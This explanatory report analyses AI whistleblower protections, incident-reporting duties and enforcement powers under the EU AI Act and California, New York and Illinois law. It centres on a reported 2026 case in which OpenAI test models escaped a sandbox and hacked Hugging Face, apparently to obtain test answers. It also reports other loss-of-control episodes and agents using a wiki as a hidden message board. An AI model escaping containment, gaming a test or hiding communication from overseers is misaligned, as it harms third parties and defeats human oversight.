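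California and Illinois both require large developers to set up an internal channel for these risk employees to report anonymously. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and brief its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that California employers who choose to notify staff of their rights in writing must do so every year and have employees acknowledge the notice.

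### Criticism of California's protections

SB 53's protections were broader in July 2025, when the bill covered contractors and would have stopped developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that worked on catastrophic risk. Under that version, an evaluator who found something alarming could have gone to the attorney general whatever the contract said. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the September text, lists the removal of contractors among the late changes. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises these amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

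Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, makes the most detailed case against the final version of SB 53. She objects that it leaves out consultants, external auditors and employees whose jobs don't directly involve the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, a threshold she calls unprecedented in whistleblower law. Employees who win in court can recover their lawyers' fees, but SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or damages. She prefers a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley proposed in May 2025, which would cover contractors and former employees and require only good faith.

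The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations also criticized the same provisions, but argued that existing law already protected AI workers and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test for an industry where researchers often disagree about risk.

Luskin somewhat overstates how much a whistleblower has to prove. SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so it can protect an employee who turns out to be wrong. California's general whistleblower law also protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports that the company broke its published framework.

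An engineer like her is unprotected if she discovers a serious danger, such as a model ability that the framework never mentioned, but the company has broken no rule. SB 53 doesn't cover employees in her job, and the general protection for reporting violations doesn't help because there is no violation. A law meant to uncover unfamiliar risks should protect her, and the business groups' point about existing law doesn't address this case.

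### Reporting to the AI Office

When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that European whistleblower protection had gaps. They urged the AI Office to open a dedicated channel that allowed anonymous communication. METR reports that the office now has an online tool for whistleblowers. Signatories agree to tell their workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

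People outside Europe can use the tool, but the legal protection mostly doesn't cover them. Most of the leading developers are American, and a researcher in San Francisco is unlikely to have a contract under EU law. SB 53 doesn't clearly protect her either, because its list of protected recipients includes federal authorities but no foreign regulator. If she sent the AI Office evidence that her employer had misled it about a model, she might have little more than the company's commitments under a voluntary code to protect her job.

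## Incident reporting, and what the events of 2026 showed

Regulators can't count on employees to report problems, so all four laws also require developers to report serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into another company's systems. California officials concluded that state law did not require OpenAI to report it, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act did.

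### Deadlines and recipients

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. The Code of Practice sets those deadlines. The table is based on METR's summary of the Code and the state laws. The New York and Illinois rules apply from 1 January 2027.

| Law | What the developer must report | To whom | How fast |
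|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | 2 days |
| EU, under the Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | AI Office | 5 days |
| EU, under the Code | Death of a person | AI Office | 10 days |
| EU, under the Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | AI Office | 15 days |
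| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York | Critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | 72 hours |
| All three states | Incident that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

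The Code gives companies more time to report a death than a disrupted power grid. This is probably because a company may need days to find out whether its model contributed to a death, while an attack on infrastructure may still be spreading.

Signatories of the Code must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the chain of events, the root cause and what the company has done or recommends doing in response. Signatories must tell users, and companies that build on their models, how to report incidents.

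California requires much less. Under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report goes to the state, not the public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with California's data breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose breaches publicly.

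### What counts as an incident

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to even one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, which the Code adds as a separate category. Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a break-in that caused no serious damage.

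California's "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

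A single injury is enough for the first and third. The second requires harm on the much larger scale set by the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can apply before anything has gone wrong outside the company, and it excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior".

The New York and Illinois laws will require developers to report incidents faster than California's does, but METR describes them as otherwise quite similar. The short list of events that developers must report is much the same.

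### When the clock starts

California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, while the Code's deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Under the Code, the company has to report a reasonable suspicion without waiting for proof.

Suppose a developer learns on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model escaped its control and permanently wiped a hospital's computer systems, and that a patient died as a result. If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, a signatory must report the disruption to the AI Office by 3 March and the death by 11 March. The developer must also report the incident to New York and Illinois by 4 March and to California by 16 March. If other patients are still in danger, it must alert an appropriate authority in each state by 2 March.

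When a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer that monitors its models badly can discover an incident late and still meet the deadline. The Code requires signatories to keep track of incidents, which helps somewhat. California requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but lets them choose the method.

### The Hugging Face incident

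In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running an internal test of how well the models could hack, and had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing so. The models apparently broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. According to KQED, they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

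Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, meaning copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint alleges that the company had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks.

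Anthropic had a similar problem when its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't prove they had had no such failures.

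### Whether California's law covered it

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials decided the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The attack clearly did not meet most of the criteria. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody is known to have died or been injured. A cyberattack by a model acting alone counts as a catastrophic risk under the law only if it could cause far more damage than was reported at Hugging Face.

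The category for deceptive models is harder to apply. The law makes an exception only for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and get around the developer's controls. OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking, and KQED writes that the models "were not told to leave the building". KQED also says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, which reads the exception too broadly.

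The state's conclusion is still defensible. Exploiting a technical flaw isn't necessarily deception, and any deception must be aimed at the developer. The episode must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which would be easier to argue after an autonomous attack on another company. Someone with the full records of the test could probably settle whether the models deceived OpenAI, but the public can't.

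California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack because the attack did too little damage. The New York and Illinois laws would probably have excluded it for the same reason if they had been in force. One of the models was unreleased, but this made no difference in California because SB 53's reporting rules expressly include incidents that arise from internal use.

### Whether the AI Act covered it

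In Europe, by contrast, the Hugging Face attack fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches well, because that category includes cyberattacks and sets no minimum number of victims or amount of financial loss. But the Act may not cover the models, because they were being tested and the Act exempts research both in its definition of a general-purpose model and in Article 2(8).

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the resulting doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. OpenAI's best argument is based on the Act's text. Measuring an unreleased model's hacking skills in a closed environment is research by any ordinary meaning of the word, and the Act has no rule that ends the research exemption if the test goes wrong.

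One of three possible answers to this concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which KQED distinguishes from the "pre-release" model. If OpenAI already offered Sol in the EU, the exemption no longer applied to it, because only the period before a model reaches the market is exempt. OpenAI could reply that it never sold the version without safeguards, but that reply is weak because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from the same pre-training run as one model.

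Another relies on Article 2(8), which does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it fits the models' accidental escape badly.

The third answer relies on the duty to assess and mitigate risks rather than on incident reporting. That duty already applies while a model is in development, at least if the developer plans to release it in Europe. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts questioned this in October, again because both companies' incidents happened during tests.

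The Commission also needs a connection with the EU market, which is harder to show when one American company's models attack another American company. According to Uuk, the open letter calling for full enforcement of the Act says that AI systems also attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's models did so, the Commission would have a much better case.

The Act probably covered Sol if the model was on sale in Europe at the time, but the case that it covered the unreleased model's part in the attack is weaker. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. That doesn't prove the company was required to, because a cautious company might report an incident and still argue later that the rules don't apply.

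### Wiener and the defenders of the narrower law

Soon after the attack, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. He said that he had worked hard to produce a bill Governor Newsom would sign, and that more work remained because AI was changing so quickly. Pho reports that by September he thought that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, and that the narrower law was a mistake.

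Wiener has a good point about incident reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general about an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Its list of incidents included a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", and the bill didn't require anyone to have been hurt. OpenAI could have disputed how much the attack increased the risk of critical harm, but would have found it much harder to argue that the attack fell outside the bill's definition of an incident.

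Newsom defended his veto by arguing that SB 1047 dealt only with the largest and most expensive models, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". That argument does little to support SB 53, which also applies only to models above a very high computation threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis makes a better case for SB 53, the narrower law, describing it as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers accountable.

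The light-touch argument against incident reporting would be that models misbehave in tests all the time, and that tests are meant to reveal how. A duty to report every case could overwhelm an emergency office with trivial reports and might discourage companies from running difficult tests. But legislators could avoid both problems by requiring reports only when a model gets into someone else's systems without permission. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident but excluded most of what happens inside a laboratory.

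### Investigations in the United States

American officials investigated the attack anyway, using older laws. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced that she was leading 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack. Alabama, one of the 15, then opened its own investigation under its consumer protection laws. OpenAI responded that it was reviewing the breach with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report and publish its findings (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

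California opened a formal investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

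Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the complaint, he accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, when it knew they were dangerous. He also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for a response but did not report one in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

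The most important new fact in the complaint is that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint doesn't describe how serious most of these episodes were, and some may have been trivial, but it alleges that others included attacks on foreign government databases holding health information and on OpenAI's own infrastructure. California learned the total through an investigation that began after Hugging Face noticed one of the attacks, not through SB 53's reporting rules.

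The first page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, which could still matter to the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies appear in its published safety framework, breaking them violates SB 53, whether or not the company had to report the attack. California's unfair competition law allows the state to rely on violations of other laws.

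### The Commission's questions

The Hugging Face attack came shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). After its first general requests to providers in August, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the attacks, as the news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

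Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. The AI Office had sent them because it found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This suggests that the disclosures, including any notification from OpenAI, fell well short of the full incident reports described in the Code.

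In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of reporting by Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents resembles the one California had pursued by subpoena.

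According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was "currently assessing the replies". If it opens investigations, it will have to take a position on how far the research exemption extends, and a company that disagreed could challenge that position in the EU's courts.

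### Proposals to change the rules

In August, OpenAI said that California's SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). The company had originally opposed the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). California's legislative session has since ended, and the governor's deadline for signing bills passed on 30 September (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026), so any further amendment will have to wait until at least 2027.

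Soares reports that some members of Congress have revived the idea of a kill switch for models that pose a severe risk. A kill switch might have shortened the attack on Hugging Face, but only if OpenAI had known its models were responsible.

The open letter also calls for the EU to develop the capacity to check what companies tell it, such as their evaluation results and the computing power they use, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations. This would help with incidents that a developer knows about and plays down. Regulators would still depend on the victim for incidents the developer hasn't noticed, just as OpenAI depended on the victim in July.

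## Powers to fine, restrict and withdraw a model

When the European Commission learns of a problem with a model, it can demand information from the company, test the model, ask the company to take it off the EU market, and fine the company. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois can sue a developer for a penalty, but none of the three state laws provides for withdrawing a model. The Commission's powers are much stronger on paper, but by early December 2026 it was publicly known to have used only the power to demand information.

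### The EU's options, from mildest to most severe

Under *Article 88*, only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's chapter on models, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator that wants action against a model must ask the Commission for it. The table gives the condition for each step.

| Step | Article | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Informal compliance dialogue | None | None |
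| Alert from the scientific panel | 90 | The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier |
| Request for documents or information | 91 | The Commission needs them to assess compliance, or the panel needs them for its work |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | The information is not enough to assess compliance, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks |
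| Request to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 54 | 93 | The request is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Request to reduce a risk | 93 | The same, and an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 | The request is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | 101 | The company broke the rules or refused a request, intentionally or negligently |
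| Review by the EU's Court of Justice | 101 | The company challenges the fine |

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls them "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. It can issue an alert if at least a simple majority of its members agree, under *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (Springlex, 2025). The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. *Article 90* (European Commission) says the Commission "may" then use its powers, so it doesn't have to act on the alert.

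A request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines for a wrong or misleading answer. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

The title of the first requests, "Simple request for information", probably comes from EU competition law. Under that law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a simple request but not for ignoring one, and it can follow up with a decision that requires the company to answer. Euractiv describes a similar procedure for AI companies, in which the Commission can fine a company only after the company fails to answer a second request. Article 101 doesn't mention two stages, so the Commission seems to have chosen a gentler procedure than the Act requires.

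### Testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Article 92* of the AI Act mentions access through an API and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, also lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the servers that run it and any access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers did.

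With that much access, the AI Office could check how a model behaves without safeguards instead of relying on the company's model report. This is the most direct answer to the complaint that the Act depends on what companies declare.

It may be harder to find people to do the testing. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the model's provider, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. The organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with the developers. These contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission has some room to appoint these organisations anyway. The model's provider can object to a particular expert.

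### What "request" means

A request under Article 93 is close to an order, because failure to comply with a requested measure is one of the grounds for a fine under Article 101. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), also treats these requests as a way of making the duties "enforceable".

The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn is weaker than a power to ban it. Article 79 of the Act requires national authorities to prohibit or restrict a dangerous AI system themselves if the company responsible doesn't correct it, but legislators didn't use this wording for models. The chapter on models also gives the Commission no means of carrying out a withdrawal, such as ordering internet providers to block a website. If a company refuses to withdraw its model, the Commission can fine it, but the model stays available until the company gives in.

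Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), an AFP report, describes the EU's position as relying on the threat of "massive fines or even bans". "Bans" is too strong a word for what Article 93 provides, though the effect may be similar for a company that wants to keep doing business in Europe.

Read literally, the European Commission's *Article 93* makes a recall, the most drastic request, easier to justify than a request to reduce a risk. The Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious grounds for concern, but it can ask for a recall if it finds the measure necessary and appropriate. A court would still be unlikely to accept a recall on weak evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a recall is hard to defend if an extra safeguard would have been enough.

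*Article 94* also gives companies the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Article 18 requires an authority to give exact reasons for a measure and, unless the matter is urgent, to allow the company at least ten working days to respond before taking it.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) compares this to competition cases, in which companies often change their behaviour to end an investigation without being found to have broken the law.

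Such a deal could affect availability without any formal restriction. A developer might promise, for example, to keep a feature out of Europe until it had added a safeguard. To outsiders, this would look like the company's own decision.

### Emergency orders

The implementing regulation gives the Commission a power that the Act doesn't mention. In urgent cases, the Commission can "order interim measures" before it opens proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It must have made a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on 10 August 2026.

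On its face, this lets the Commission block a model, perhaps even before launch, but a company could challenge it. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that ask it to work out the details of evaluations and of proceedings leading to fines. Under the EU treaties, it can't use a regulation of this kind to add an essential new power to a law passed by Parliament and the member states, and the power to keep a product off the market looks like more than a procedural detail.

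The Commission could reasonably reply by citing *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice accepted that it could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force didn't mention them. The Court reasoned that without such measures the Commission's final decisions might come too late to have any effect. However, that regulation let the Commission require companies to end an infringement, while Article 93 only lets it "request" that they withdraw a model. The company's argument seems slightly stronger on the text, but a court might well be reluctant to leave the Commission helpless in a real emergency.

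Even a valid order would depend on the company's cooperation. Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim order as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to fine the company for the underlying infringement.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it quickly by blocking access from the EU, and products built on the model then stop working there. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, cites the American restrictions on two Anthropic models in June as an example of how fast this can happen.

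Published weights are harder to recall. Suppose a developer puts a model's weights online on 1 March, 50,000 people in Europe download them, and the Commission requests a recall on 1 April. The developer can delete its own download page and ask other sites to remove their copies, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

The request also binds only the provider. "Making available on the market" means supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, according to the definition reproduced by Springlex. A student who runs a downloaded copy at home isn't supplying anything. A company that sells a chatbot built on the model is supplying something, but the Commission or a national authority would have to act against the chatbot under the rules for AI systems.

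The Act defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, but has no separate definition for models. The Commission would probably ask the provider to do what it reasonably could, and a court would be unlikely to uphold a fine for failing to do the impossible. For open-weight models, the useful time to impose a restriction is before publication, when the Commission has the least evidence and its legal power is most doubtful.

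### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is the turnover, then

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies. This is a maximum fine, although it is sometimes called a floor, and it allows the Commission to fine a small company more than 3% of its turnover. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum would be one and a half times its annual turnover.

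Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. The 3% limit applies to every violation in Article 101, including a misleading answer to a question. Christoph writes that the limit falls to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model, but the current text has no such lower tier.

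The maximum fine may not be enough to make a company withdraw a profitable model. Suppose the company with a turnover of €20 billion earns a quarter of it in the EU. The maximum fine would equal about six weeks of its European revenue. If it expected to earn more than that by keeping the model on sale, it could choose to pay the fine.

In other areas the EU deals with continued refusal through periodic penalties that grow each day. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, they can reach 5% of a company's average daily turnover. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" but doesn't set an amount or clearly allow the Commission to impose one. The Commission would have to make a new request and fine the company again. Few large companies would want to spend years in open conflict with the regulator of one of their biggest markets, so the threat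 of fines is probably stronger than their size suggests.

### From preliminary findings to the Court

The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The company then has at least 21 days to reply and can ask to see the Commission's file. Its reply can be no longer than 50 pages, not counting annexes. When the Commission sets the fine, it considers how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and what the company promised under the Code of Practice.

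The Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time while a case is before the Court does not count.

OpenAI already had duties under the Act when its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but Article 101 began to apply only on 2 August, so the company could argue that a fine for the attack itself would be retroactive. This argument wouldn't cover failures that continued into August, or false answers to the Commission's later questions about the attack.

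The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, though in practice a company would first go to the General Court, the lower of the institution's two courts. The power to change fines doesn't cover a request to withdraw a model, but the company could still ask the judges to annul the request, since refusing to comply has legal consequences. Going to court doesn't automatically suspend a measure. To keep its model on the market during the case, a developer would have to persuade a judge to suspend the request, and show that waiting for the ruling would do it serious and irreparable harm.

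### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office dated its first formal requests for information 24 August. The Commission said they went to more than 30 companies but didn't name them. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

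The questions fell into two groups. One covered copyright and transparency, and seems to have gone to most of the companies. The other covered safety and security. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
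- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been the main targets of the requests, even though these came weeks after their models had attacked other organisations. Virkkunen said the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies that weren't yet in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission wouldn't say in September whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. The questions it later asked both companies about their incidents were separate from these requests.

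The August requests therefore look more like a general inspection than a response to the attacks. They may have mattered most for companies that had avoided the AI Office until then.

### Whether anything has followed

The Commission hasn't announced any evaluation under Article 92, request under Article 93 or fine, although by early December it was reportedly preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. No model is publicly known to have left the European market because of these powers. An informal promise to delay a release could stay secret, so the powers could have had some influence that isn't on the public record.

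Some official testing has taken place outside the AI Office. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos months earlier. Tests that rely on access a company has offered don't show how the Commission would handle a company that refused.

Another case could test the power to fine more directly than the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report, but wouldn't say when. Cornelißen notes that the date matters because Article 55 forbids undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the episode weeks before the company confirmed it. The case has an obvious European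 connection, but using someone's wiki without permission may not count as a serious incident.

### Staff and critics

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan counted 36 in the responsible unit in July. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports a reply that Virkkunen gave to a member of the European Parliament before enforcement began. She put the whole office at more than 140 people, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The two figures for the unit may simply reflect different dates or ways of counting.

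The EU has roughly two supervisory staff for each model above its systemic-risk threshold, based on Epoch AI's count of about 18 such models in May 2026. These staff have to read safety frameworks, follow up on incidents and prepare cases that could end in court against companies with far more lawyers. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as now.

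The office can draw on ENISA, the scientific panel and outside experts. When enforcement began, the European Commission announced that the office had also recruited Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on AI safety. All of them can help test a model, but they can't replace the officials who have to build a legal case.

Criticism grew in the autumn. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported doubts among legal experts about how far the Commission's powers extend when models escape from tests. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. The November open letter, which Uuk also covered, urged EU leaders to ensure that enforcement goes beyond asking questions.

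The Commission replies that enforcement is already happening. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore," according to Cornelißen. He told AI companies to "get their house in order" and added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall their models. In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that AI must remain under human control and that the Commission would take "all necessary steps", according to Bot Mutiny.

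The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act suggests that it may open proceedings under the AI Act quickly but take much longer to impose fines. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the Digital Services Act's duties taking effect in 2023, and against several other platforms later, but imposed no fines in the first year. X received its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025, two years after the proceedings began.

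By that standard, four months of questions isn't especially slow. But delay matters more for AI, because developers replace their leading models every few months, while a platform such as X is still much the same product after two years. A fine in 2028 for a model released in 2026 might punish the company, but it would do little to protect anyone from that model. The critics are right that the Commission needs to be able to act faster than it has against platforms, but their argument is weaker if they treat the lack of a fine by December as proof that it won't.

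### Lawsuits in the three states

State enforcement is simpler. The attorney general sues the developer, and a court decides whether to impose a civil penalty.

| Law | Who can seek or impose the penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission imposes it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation |
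| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Attorney general, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Attorney general, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The amount depends on how severe the violation is. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't, because its penalty clause covers only large developers.

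For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that amount. A developer of that size would have to commit several hundred violations in California before its total penalties came close to the EU maximum. The higher penalties in New York and Illinois narrow the gap only slightly, since four violations could cost up to $10 million there, compared with $4 million in California.

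The laws leave courts to decide how to count violations, and the total penalty depends on that count. If a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge and skips the test for five models, the state could claim five violations. The developer might answer that it made one decision and so committed only one violation.

A company this large would probably fear the lawsuit more than the penalty. It would have to hand over internal documents and its managers might have to testify, and customers, investors and other regulators would read what they disclosed. The Commission can obtain much of the same evidence without going to court, but keeps most of it confidential.

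### Whether an American court could withdraw a model

None of the three laws mentions withdrawal, but state courts can issue orders against companies under older laws. California's unfair competition law lets a judge order a company to stop an unlawful business practice. In a public nuisance case, a judge can order the company to remove the source of the harm. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California relies on both laws and seeks an injunction as well as penalties. New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law.

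A court could in theory order a developer to stop offering a model, but such an order would be hard to win. Judges try to fit an injunction to the harm, and the natural remedy for harm from unsafe testing is safer testing. California's case is mainly about how OpenAI tested its models, so even a complete victory for the state would be unlikely to make ChatGPT unavailable. OpenAI could also argue that shutting down a chatbot restricts speech protected by the First Amendment.

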